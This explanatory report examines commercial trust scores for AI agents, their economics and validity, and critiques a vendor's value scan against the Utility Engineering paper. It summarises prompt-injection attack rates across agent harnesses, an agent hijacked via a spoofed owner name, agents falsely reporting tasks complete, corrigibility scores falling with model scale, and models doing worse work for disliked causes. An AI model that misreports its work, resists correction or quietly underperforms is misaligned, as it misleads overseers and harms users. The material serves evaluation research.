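# Trust scores for AI agents: what the products measure, who pays for them and how they could be made reliable

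## What is sold as a trust score for an AI agent

A trust score for an AI agent is a number or grade that a company sells or publishes as a summary of how far people can rely on the agent. Companies have sold these scores since 2025, as businesses started to give agents work that used to need an employee with a login.

A bank is considering a supplier's customer service agent that will look up balances, change addresses and reverse charges. The bank has seen a demonstration and read the brochure, but it has learned little from them about what the agent will do if the ten-thousandth request includes a document in which a fraudster has hidden an instruction. It cannot inspect the underlying model, which a third company probably made. It could test the agent itself, at some expense and with little experience of such testing. Or it could use somebody else's rating, such as 86 out of 100, which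 is easy to enter in a procurement form. How much weight the bank should give that rating depends first on what the rater examined, which varies widely between products.

### Agents, harnesses and traces

An AI agent is a language model joined to instructions, memory and tools so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Definitions differ in the details. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues required an agent to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change things outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions. In practice they looked for at least three tool calls (requests to outside software, such as a database or an email program) without step-by-step guidance.

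*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is everything except the model: the prompts, memory, tools, permissions and the code that runs them. It determines how tools are presented to the model, what stays in the model's context, how errors are returned to it, and when it tries again or gives up. Changing the harness can therefore turn a strong performer into a weak one, as *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) points out.

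For safety, the difference can be very large. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used 128 test cases in which an agent has an ordinary job to do and meets a malicious instruction planted in its working material. Each case was run three times in a sealed environment. With the model GLM-5.2, the attack succeeded in 12.6% of runs in a harness called Nanobot and 54.7% in one called OpenClaw. MiniMax M3 was safer than GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw but less safe in Nanobot. Another language model graded the runs, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. A safety score for a model therefore can't be used as a score for an agent built on it. Task completion rates don't measure an agent's safety either. GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw completed 95.3% of its ordinary jobs, and even pointed out a concrete security risk in 92.2% of runs, although the attack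 succeeded in more than half of all runs.

The third term is the trace, the record of an agent's steps, including its tool calls and, where available, its written reasoning. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separates the trace from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its trace by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A rater who reads the closing message without checking the database has graded only the agent's claim that it booked the flight.

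### What the products observe

An agent's configuration files, which list its tools, permissions and add-ons, are the easiest evidence to collect. *SignalSentinel.Scanner 2.5.0*, a program in the public software package library NuGet, scans these files and gives a grade out of 100. Such a scan can detect a dangerous permission, but it can't show how the agent uses that permission because it doesn't run the agent.

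Other products put test questions to the agent and score the answers. AgentSeal sends 191 hostile prompts, 82 designed to extract information and 109 to inject instructions, and scores the replies by fixed rules. This group also includes value scans, which their sellers say reveal what an agent or its model prefers or values. Agents can be compared because the rater controls the conditions, but their answers may poorly predict how they act when they have access to a customer's account.

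Live traces give more direct evidence of an agent's work. In *Delivering operational trust for AI agents*, the software company Collibra describes a score from 0 to 100 that it computes from the verdicts of LLM judges, which are language models that grade the output or conduct of other models. Sellers can also check traces for drift, a change in an agent's behaviour over time against a stated baseline.

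Some raters work without the developer's cooperation. Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026), for example, ranks more than 100 agents using public documents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines the public registry of user feedback in ERC-8004, a protocol for agents that do business over blockchains. Audit evidence consists of the policies, test results and records that an auditor asks to see. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, calls for such evidence, and Credo AI, which sells governance software, offers it to customers as a path to independent audit.

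These categories overlap. Collibra, for example, shows an agent's AIUC-1 status next to its own score, so a single screen may show two judgements based on quite different evidence.

Whatever the evidence, somebody has to reduce it to one figure. *AgentAudit* (2026), a research framework, gives the arithmetic openly. It has ten component scores $S_i$, among them memory, tool selection and security, and adds them up with weights:

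$$CTS = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i S_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i = 1$$

An average like this can hide a serious failure. With equal weights, an agent that scored 90 on nine components and 20 on security would get a total of 83. *AgentAudit* therefore caps the total at 30 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or less. The same ten measurements yield 83 without the cap and 30 with it, and a buyer who sees only the total cannot tell which rule the rater used.

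### Who buys, who reads and who pays

In the simplest arrangement, the company that uses the agents buys the score and reads it. Collibra and Zypero Intellect both sell their products this way. Zypero Intellect's AegentIQ monitors agents for risk teams in banking, insurance and retail, and lets those teams choose the metrics and weights. The teams also want reports they can defend to auditors and regulators, so the final reader may be someone who neither paid for the score nor chose its weights.

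A certificate is a third party's statement that a product met a written standard on a given date. The agent's developer usually pays for it and then shows the result to customers, which creates a conflict of interest. Some scores are free, such as the letter grade AgentGraph gives to any agent whose web address a visitor pastes into a box. A non-commercial project is also under way. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* sets out plans for an open, neutral rating service, part of a collaboration with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports.

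The available market figures are rough and cover larger categories that include trust scores. In February, the research firm Gartner put 2026 spending on AI governance at $492 million in *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026). In August, Gartner (2026) forecast spending on AI governance platforms at $275 million in 2026 and $462 million in 2027, as part of a market for "securing AI" worth $2.8 billion in 2026 and $4.8 billion in 2027. Gartner may have defined the category differently in August. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), 524 companies worked in AI assurance of every kind in Britain, with about 12,500 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024.

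Demand is likely to grow. Collibra cites a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and IT leaders, published in January 2026, in which 23% of organisations used agents at least moderately, 74% expected to by 2027, and 21% had mature governance for them. Sellers are still entering the market. For example, The Agile Brand Guide's *Cyara Launches Agentic CX Trust Platform to Provide Independent Proof* (2026) describes a product, announced on 2 November, that checks live customer conversations handled by people or AI agents.

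### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it or makes trivial changes to its wording. It is valid if it measures what it is named for, and the best evidence of validity is that the result predicts later behaviour. A bathroom scale that always reads 5 kg too much is reliable but wrong. Repeated weighing won't reveal the error, so the owner has to check it against a second scale that he has reason to trust.

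A trust score can be checked against the agent's later record. If agents that score 90 go on to leak data or pay out false refunds as often as agents that score 60, the score is invalid, even if it is consistent. A bathroom scale that adds 5 kg to everyone still ranks people correctly, but a faulty test of agents may rank them wrongly, because it may score agents on one harness too high and agents on another too low.

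Even reliability takes work to measure in agents, because their behaviour varies between runs. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time. It would pass a single-attempt test three times in four, but would pass a test that requires three successes in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, measured how much scores varied between runs for five agent configurations on 108 tasks. Depending on the configuration, 18 to 46% of tasks moved between score bands over five runs. They also found problems with validity, as some passing results had no traceable computation behind them and some agents falsely reported a task as complete. More runs would make the average score steadier but would not make these results valid.

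### Why a cheap score can drive out a costly one

Buyers of most products find out when they have bought a bad one, and economists sort goods by how that happens. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists: The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives clothes as an example of search goods, which a buyer can inspect beforehand, and wine as an example of experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns by consuming them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods in 1973 for cases such as car repair or medical treatment, where the customer may never learn whether the service was the right one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that the customer may therefore still worry after the repair is done and the bill is paid.

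A trust score is largely a credence good, meaning that buyers struggle to judge its quality even after using it, because the failures that matter most are rare. Suppose an agent fails seriously once in 5,000 tasks on average, and the bank gives it 2,000 tasks in the first six months. The chance of no serious failure in that time is (1 − 1/5,000)^2,000, or about 67%. For an agent ten times safer, it is about 96%. Most banks would see a clean record with either agent, and a bank that had relied on a worthless score for the worse one would probably renew its subscription. If the agent does fail, the rater can answer that 86 out of 100 never meant zero failures.

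*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains what happens in a market where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not, with used cars as its main example. The same reasoning applies to trust scores. In an example with invented prices, a careful assessment, with hundreds of sandboxed runs and people who read the traces, costs the rater $20,000, and a quick scan costs $200. A buyer would pay $30,000 for the first and nothing for the second, but both produce a number out of 100. If half the scores on offer are careful ones, a buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $15,000 for either. At that price the careful raters lose $5,000 on every job, so they leave the market. Buyers who understand this will then pay almost nothing for a score, while the others will go on paying for quick scans.

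AgentGraph advertises its grade as instant, whereas approval under the Common Criteria, an established scheme for certifying the security of IT products, took six months to a year on average. The UK government reports that many firms opted out of the scheme because of the cost.

It is harder to establish whether cheap scores have already displaced careful ones. The UK government calls the quality of assurance services "currently unclear" and found that none of the existing certifications were issued by an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national body that checks certifiers. It also cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* lists information asymmetries, the starting point of Akerlof's argument, among four barriers to the market.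 *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) reports that developers have no standard way to demonstrate trustworthy performance and that buyers cannot consistently reward it. These sources show that the conditions for a market in lemons exist, but they do not measure how many careful raters have left or never started.

A configuration scan is cheap because it does a small job, but it can still be useful. It may catch a risky permission that a month of interviews would miss. The problem arises when a scan and a more extensive assessment use the same name and the same scale.

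### What developers publish about safety

A buyer who distrusts the raters could turn to the developer's own safety documents, but often there are none. Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidate agents, chose 30 and looked for 45 items of public information about each, as of 31 December 2025. Eight of the items concern safety, including guardrails, sandboxing, outside tests and known incidents. The researchers found no information for 135 of the resulting 240 safety fields.

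The AI Agent Index found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. It documented such testing for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI Codex. Nine of the 30 had results on capability benchmarks. Only four had a system card, a formal report on tests and risks, for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Among the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, these four were also the only ones with any published safety evaluation of the agent, according to the Index's *Further Details*.

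Leon Staufer said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers "tick the AI safety box" with material on the underlying language model and disclose little or nothing about the agent they have built on it. This should worry a buyer because, as the results from HarnessRisk show, a developer may have tested the model thoroughly and still know little about the agent.

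Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own for the index, and "none found" means only that they found nothing public. A supplier may well show test results to a serious customer under a confidentiality agreement. Developers sent substantive comments on the entries for only four of the 30 agents, and developers may have published more since the cut-off.

The gaps are widest for the kind of agent the bank wants to buy. Among agents for business workflows, 69 of 104 safety fields (66%) were empty, compared with 44% for chat products. HubSpot, whose Breeze agents work on companies' customer records, reported that an outside firm had done penetration testing but published neither the method nor the results. A rater who works from public documents finds the same gaps and has to decide whether to lower an agent's score because its developer hasn't published the information.

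## The Pitstop's value scan and the paper it cites

On 16 April 2026 The Pitstop, a security project in Buenos Aires, published a post titled *Your AI Agent Has Hidden Values It Won't Tell You About*. In it, Lynchini (2026) warned readers that every AI agent inherits a value system from its underlying model and would deny having it. The post ends with an invitation to run a free scan for "hidden value systems, behavioral drift, and emergent preferences". Such a scan may tempt a buyer who finds little in a developer's safety documents and wants to know what was left out.

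The Pitstop is a tiny vendor. Its home page lists a team of one founder, Nicholas Lynch, and an AI agent called Beeglie, whose name is on the post. All its tools are free, and its page on Product Hunt, a website where developers announce new products, showed two followers. The case is therefore a poor guide to how larger companies behave. It is still worth examining because The Pitstop names the research behind its offer, so anyone can compare the post with the paper and the paper with the scanner.

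The value scan cites *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Center for AI Safety and two American universities. The paper examines whether a language model's choices between possible events are consistent, as if the model ranked all the events on one scale. Economists call the numbers on such a scale utilities.

### How the paper turns choices into numbers

The researchers assembled 500 short descriptions of possible events. Some are trivial, such as receiving a kayak, and some are grave, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth. Others concern AI, such as Japan granting citizenship to a selection of AIs. The researchers tested 23 models, 18 open-source and five proprietary. They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they repeated each prompt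 ten times because a model's answers can vary.

The researchers also asked each question again with the two options swapped. When GPT-4o, a model OpenAI introduced in 2024, had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option came first. When the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they cut it to $1,000, it took the car in both. They concluded that a model that always answers A is indifferent between the options and has no other way to indicate this. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and scales built from averaged answers predicted the models' other choices markedly better. A shorter test that used only one order would have wrongly recorded a firm preference for whichever option came first.

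The next step converts the percentages into utilities. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, a statistical model that treats the utility of an outcome as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a language model chooses outcome $x$ over outcome $y$ is then

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

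Here $d$ is the gap between the two means relative to the spread of the two curves, and $\Phi$ converts that gap into a probability. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.5, a horse has a mean of 0.5, and both have a variance of 0.5. Then $d$ is 1 and $\Phi(1)$ is about 0.84, so the language model should choose the kayak in about 84% of answers. The researchers work backward from the percentages, using a computer to search for the means and variances that fit them best.

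The researchers asked about only some of the 124,750 possible pairs that 500 outcomes make. After a random first batch, their program kept choosing pairs whose utilities looked close and whose outcomes it had compared least often, because those answers would add the most information.

A model's choices may not fit on a single scale. If it prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak, no set of scores for the three can match all its choices. The researchers found that such cycles became rarer as models grew more capable, and that a single scale predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also gave similar rankings when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or changed the option labels. This is good evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show whether a model that picks the kayak on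 a questionnaire would act on that preference in any other setting.

### From utilities to exchange rates on lives

The most alarming numbers in the post come from a further calculation. The researchers created outcomes of the form "N units of X", for example different numbers of lives in different countries, and measured their utilities in the same way. They then fitted a curve for each country:

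$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln(N) + b_X$$

The logarithm means that each additional life adds less utility than the one before. The slope $a_X$ measures how strongly the model's utility responds to the number of lives, and $b_X$ is the utility of a single life, since $\ln(1) = 0$. An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another.

With invented values, let one Japanese life have a utility of 1.15 and one American life a utility of 0, and let the American slope be 0.5. The number of American lives that matches one Japanese life is then

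$$N = e^{(1.15 - 0)/0.5} = e^{2.3} \approx 10$$

Mazeika and colleagues report this rate for GPT-4o, but it depends heavily on the slope. With a slope of 1, the same gap gives a rate of about 3, and with a slope of 0.25, about 100. If both utilities have a variance of 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life in about 87% of answers in all three cases. If a model's answers depend little on the number of people, a moderate preference can produce an extreme exchange rate. The researchers dropped any group whose curve fitted badly, but a flat curve can fit very well.

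A model that prefers one nationality to another in 87% of answers is biased, whatever the exchange rate. But "ten Americans for one Japanese" is the point at which two fitted curves reach the same height, which doesn't mean that GPT-4o would carry out that trade.

### Comparing the post with the paper

Lynchini copied most of the main findings correctly and made some errors of wording and labelling:

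| Claim by Lynchini | Finding by Mazeika and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Preference cycles fall below 1% in frontier models | The same, for the largest models |
| GPT-4o trades about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life | The same |
| GPT-4o trades about 10 Christian lives for 1 atheist life | The same |
| GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's | The same |
| Models choose their highest-utility outcome over 60% of the time | The same for the largest models, in answers to questions such as which painting to save from a fire |
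| GPT-4o would deny all these preferences | GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people |
| "Corrigibility decrease with scale" of 64% | Corrigibility scores fall with scale; the 64% is a correlation, as the post itself explains elsewhere, and not the size of the fall |
| Instrumental reasoning has a correlation of −55.6% with scale | The quantity that falls is an error score, so larger models show more of this reasoning |

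The ranking of countries is a more serious error. Lynchini lists Nigerian and Pakistani lives as "valued below baseline" without naming the baseline, and most readers will conclude that GPT-4o places a low value on those lives. The paper's text reports nearly the opposite, that GPT-4o values American lives well below Chinese lives and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Nigeria appears only in a chart that measures every country against Japan. Lynchini may have misread the chart's units, which are the number of lives from each country that GPT-4o treats as equal to one Japanese life, so a smaller number means a higher value per life. A bank that relied on the post would check its agent for bias against Pakistani customers but might not check for bias against Americans.

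Lynchini also misreads the finding on how the models value time. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum after 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve, $1/(1+kt)$, fitted GPT-4o's answers much better than an exponential one, $e^{-rt}$. Lynchini concludes that models give too much weight to the near term, which would leave agents open to "act now" scams. The researchers conclude the opposite, that the models put considerable weight on the distant future.

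Both readings have some basis in the shape of the curve. Take a hyperbolic curve with $k = 0.1$ per month and an exponential curve that agrees with it at one year. A dollar due in one month is worth 91 cents on the hyperbolic curve and 94 cents on the exponential one, so the hyperbolic chooser is slightly more impatient. At five years the values are 14 cents and 2 cents, so the hyperbolic chooser is far more patient. Lynchini reports only the impatience and attributes it to the paper. Linking that impatience to scams is speculation, because the models in the experiment were offered sums of money and nobody tried to trick them.

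The post overstates the result on corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, more than any other. Lynchini writes that larger models "increasingly resist having their values changed" and that every model update makes an agent harder to correct. Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes, described a future in which the model's preference between them had flipped, and calculated whether the model ranked that future lower when its original preference was stronger. Larger models did so more consistently, which lowered their corrigibility scores. The researchers state that these results do not show present-day models actively resisting changes to their values.

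The score may also be lower for a model that reacts as most people would want. The strongest preferences in the set presumably include preferring a fall in poverty to an asteroid strike, and a model that dislikes the prospect of coming to prefer the asteroid will get a lower score. The same paper also reports that researchers succeeded in changing a model's preferences. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This is a small model, so the result doesn't show whether large ones are harder to change, but Lynchini offers no evidence that they are.

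Lynchini leaves out two results that would have made the post less frightening. The first is that larger models became strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion, though with exceptions. The second concerns drift, which The Pitstop offers to scan for. The researchers inserted their preference questions into long records of software repair work to see whether the surrounding material would change the answers, and the rankings stayed highly stable. They also followed seven outcomes across ten points in the text. The trend lines for GPT-4o mini had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07, on a scale from about −3 to 3. If those slopes are per point, the steepest adds up to a small change of about 0.6 over the whole text. The paper therefore gives no support to the idea that preferences drift during ordinary work, but the test covered only one kind of material in a single sitting. An agent's preferences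 could still change over months or when its developer replaces the model.

Even an accurate summary of the paper might not apply to a buyer's agent. The proprietary models in the study were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, and developers had replaced all of them with newer models by the time of the post. The researchers also questioned models without the instructions, memory and tools that an agent has. Instructions can change a model's utilities a great deal. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. Telling a model to play a politician is extreme, and "You are a helpful bank assistant" may change its utilities much less. A seller of value scans would have to test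 the agent with its real instructions to find out how much they matter.

### What the scanner checks

A scanner has to ask the model many questions to find hidden values by the paper's method. The Pitstop's published descriptions contain no such questions. They are also inconsistent about how much the scanner does. *Beta Tester Brief* (Lynchini and Beeglie, 2026) gives the number of checks as both 20 and 24, and the running time as 5 to 10 seconds. The home page gives 27 checks and less than two minutes. The fullest account, in The Pitstop's *Scan Privacy Policy* (2026), is presented as a complete list of 27 checks but describes only 21.

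All 21 checks concern the agent's configuration, files, backups or permissions. For example, the scanner looks for an agent that anyone on the network can control without a password, access keys stored in plain text, and a configuration file without a backup from the past week. One check, in the category "behavioral integrity", verifies that sandboxing, logging and similar controls apply to any further agents that the main agent starts, but it doesn't observe how any of those agents behave.

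The remaining six checks probably don't include a preference test. The Pitstop states that the scanner doesn't access network services, so it couldn't question a model such as GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's computers. The company deserves credit for publishing the scanner's code, which a customer with some technical skill can read to see whether it includes such a test. Few buyers of a trust score will be able to check a seller's claims so directly.

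The short running time is also evidence, but weaker than the lack of any question in the published checks. Asking about every pair of the 500 outcomes, in both orders and ten times each, would take almost 2.5 million answers. Even a tenth of the pairs would take about 250,000, or more than 2,000 a second for a two-minute scan. But a much smaller test could fit into two minutes. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs and need only 900 answers, although testing so few would reveal little about a "value system".

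The vendor classifies the scanner more accurately in *The AI Agent Liability Gap* (Lynch and Beeglie, 2026), which proposes six layers of security for agents and puts the 27-check scan in the first, "Static Assessment". Tests with hostile scenarios belong to the second layer and monitoring of behaviour to the fourth. So under the company's own scheme, the free scan is an inspection of settings, and detecting drift in behaviour is a separate job.

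On the same day as the post about values, Lynchini (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, made a similar offer based on a different paper. In that study, 20 researchers spent two weeks attacking agents that ran on OpenClaw, the harness for which The Pitstop built its scanner. One attacker took control of an agent by using its owner's display name. Lynchini promises that the scan tests for all the listed weaknesses, including false identities. The product is more closely related to this research than the value scan is to the paper on values, since one check verifies that the agent has a rule about who may send it direct messages. However, the check doesn't stage the attack to see whether the rule works.

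### What a rise from 43 to 100 measures

The scanner adds up its checks, giving more weight to severe problems, and produces a score out of 100 with a letter grade. In a press release, The Pitstop (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent whose score rose from 43 (F) to 100 (A+) in about 70 minutes, after fixes to tool access, sub-agent sandboxing, prompt-injection defences and audit logs. The release calls the agent a production agent, but Lynch, in *The Pitstop*, calls it "one of our test agents".

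None of those fixes changes the language model. Mazeika and colleagues had to train even a small model further to change its preferences. If the model preferred Japanese lives to American ones when the agent had an F, it presumably still did 70 minutes later, when the agent had an A+. The score more than doubled in that time, so it cannot be a measure of the model's supposed hidden values.

The HarnessRisk results showed that the harness matters a great deal, so the fixes may well have made the agent safer. But the press release doesn't give the rate of successful attacks before and after the fixes. The only evidence of improvement is the score, and the scanner supplies the commands for fixing whatever it marks down, so an owner who runs them all should expect to get close to 100. The result shows that the agent now satisfies The Pitstop's list, which is useful if the list is good. The items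 on passwords and access keys are plainly worth having.

The scan is free, and the beta terms provide it "as-is", so a user who gets a wrong grade has no fee to recover. But a business would lose money if it took an A+ as clearance for the agent's values and then had to compensate customers whom the agent had treated unfairly. Insurers could lose money too. The Pitstop presents its wider framework to them as a basis for underwriting AI liability, and an insurer that used this grade to set a premium would be basing it on the agent's settings. The company's other free scanner, which it advertises with warnings about European fines, also works from a configuration that the user pastes in.

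### A proposal to certify values

A product that used the paper's method would look quite different. Ren, Lee and colleagues describe one in *UtilityLens*, a 2025 business proposal from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The group, which includes two people whose names also appear on the paper, writes that it co-authored the underlying research. They planned to give a customer's model forced choices, calculate its utilities and compare them with those of other models or with a profile chosen by the customer. They promised certification before launch and continuous monitoring of "value drift" to banks, insurers and software companies that deploy agents.

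They budgeted about $5.5 million for the first year, including $2.2 million (40%) for the computing needed to question models. Unlike the Pitstop's free scan, their subscriptions would start at around $120,000 a year and rise to $500,000, and a detailed audit or repair project would cost between $75,000 and $300,000.

Ren and colleagues' first product was to flag departures from a "default human-ethical baseline", and somebody would have had to decide what that baseline contained. The citizens' assembly in the paper only partly avoids that decision, because its members were language models playing Americans, six for each question. Developers would pay for their own certificates, which creates the usual conflict of interest, and the company that certified a model's values would also earn more by selling repairs to those values.

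If the paper's result on software records holds more widely, monitoring for drift would probably find little change until the next model release. Customers might then be paying up to $500,000 a year mainly to learn that a new version of a model differs from the old one, which a single test at each release could show. The certificate's value would depend on whether a model that picks A over B on a questionnaire also acts that way with a customer's account, which other researchers have since studied.

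## Whether a model's stated preferences predict what it does

A company that faithfully copied the method of *Utility Engineering* could tell a bank how a model ranks outcomes when forced to choose between them. The bank needs to know whether its agent will reverse a charge for a Pakistani customer as readily as for an American one, and the ranking helps only if it predicts decisions of that kind. Researchers have tested such predictions in several ways since 2025 and found that they hold for some kinds of behaviour but not others. The results also depended heavily on the form of the questionnaire.

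### Letting the model decline to choose

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) first tested the questionnaire. They asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in every pair of the 11 countries from the exchange-rate calculation, in both orders and three times over. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose the middle in every comparison, so all 11 countries got the same score.

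Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to choices between different numbers of lives. Khan and colleagues' experiment therefore didn't recalculate the rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life, and it can't show that this figure is wrong. It does show that GPT-4o stops ranking countries when the form allows it not to.

In replies to other critics, Mantas Mazeika defended forced choices by arguing that averaging the results from both orders of the options already allows for indifference. That is a good answer to the objection that order effects produced the rankings. Khan and colleagues' four-point test supports it, since they also used both orders and still got a ranking. The robustness checks in Mazeika's paper help less, because translating the questions into another language still forces the model to choose.

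More importantly for a buyer, Mazeika also conceded that the exchange rates came much closer to 1, the rate at which every life counts equally, when the researchers let models reason before answering. He thinks the models still have utilities, but that these depend on how much computing goes into an answer. One critic reran the questions with wording that spelled out who would die under each option, and GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker.

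Khan and colleagues found similar sensitivity in a task closer to office work. They had five models rate pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions. So did telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. An agent's harness usually gives the model a role and may make it reason first, so a scan of the model without its harness can miss both effects.

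GPT-4o may still treat nationalities differently even though it gave neutral answers. Developers train models to avoid offensive answers, and "no preference" is the inoffensive reply to a question about whose life is worth more. But the result should worry anyone who buys a value scan, because a seller could make the same model look biased or unbiased by removing or adding the "no preference" option.

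*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 24 models and 16 general values, such as truthfulness and privacy. It compared each model's stated ranking of the values with the ranking implied by its choices in 3,000 written dilemmas. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, they chose one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

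The agreement between the two rankings depended heavily on where the researchers allowed neutral answers. They measured it with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the researchers forced every choice. It rose to about 0.7 when they allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions and left them out of the ranking, presumably because many of the forced answers had been nearly random. When they also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, which had made too few definite choices to give a stable ranking.

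A seller could honestly report either 0.2 or 0.7 for Llama, and few buyers would know to ask which answers the test had allowed. Even the higher figure only compares the model's answers to abstract questions with its answers to more detailed dilemmas, in which it still only says what it would do.

### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they have ranked highly. They measured the utilities of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, for four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, so they captured the models' stated preferences very well.

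The researchers then gave the models four writing tasks: persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that if the text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the outcome. The model had ranked one outcome in its top third and the other in its bottom third. Three other language models, which couldn't see the promised outcomes, judged 8,400 pairs of texts. The texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so chance could easily explain the margin.

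On its own, that figure would be hard to interpret. The models might already write as well as they can whatever is at stake, or the judges might be unable to tell a good essay from a fair one. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran the competition again with one good cause throughout, a healthcare project at a children's hospital, and added a plain instruction to try hard to one prompt in each pair. The texts with that instruction won 76.8% of comparisons. The models did have room to improve, and the judges noticed when they improved. Two further comparisons used the same tasks and judges:

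| Difference between the two prompts | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try hard, against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", against "a skilled essayist" (or translator, and so on) | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The harmful causes, which included research on bioweapons that target ethnic groups, made the writing worse even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. The models must therefore have processed the sponsor's promise, at least when it was appalling. Zhou and Ackerman also found that a stronger preference, meaning a wider gap in utility between the two outcomes, didn't reliably raise the win rate. Neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays. A promise to save 1,000 people produced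 no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake.

This is strong evidence that the questionnaire does not uncover goals a model will work towards. It is weaker evidence that a bank can ignore the preferences, because the experiment measured the quality of texts, and an agent can favour one customer over another when granting refunds without working any harder. The researchers also left out the latest frontier models because of the cost.

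They had also chosen tasks on which extra effort could raise scores. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, Ackerman explains that a strong plea for effort didn't raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, apparently because models do their best on those by default. A preferred outcome can't improve work that is already as good as the model can make it, but a disliked one could still make it worse. Ackerman reports a hint of this among the pairs with the widest gap in utility, where the preferred side won significantly more often. That result came entirely from the political policies, and the models seemed to be writing worse for policies they had ranked low. For a bank, an agent that quietly does poor work for some customers would be a bigger problem than one that fails to do exceptional work for others.

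One reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful causes had changed the models' writing in the same prompts, and that their written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The reply is reasonable for these seven models, but a more capable model might recognize more often that the competition is fake.

### Where preferences do show

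Models' stated preferences predicted their advice much better than they predicted their effort in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, gave five unnamed frontier models every pair from a list of 72 possible recipients of donations and asked which of the two they preferred. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which of the two a user should give to. The rank correlation between preference and advice was between 0.94 and 0.98. When the researchers asked the models to divide $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91.

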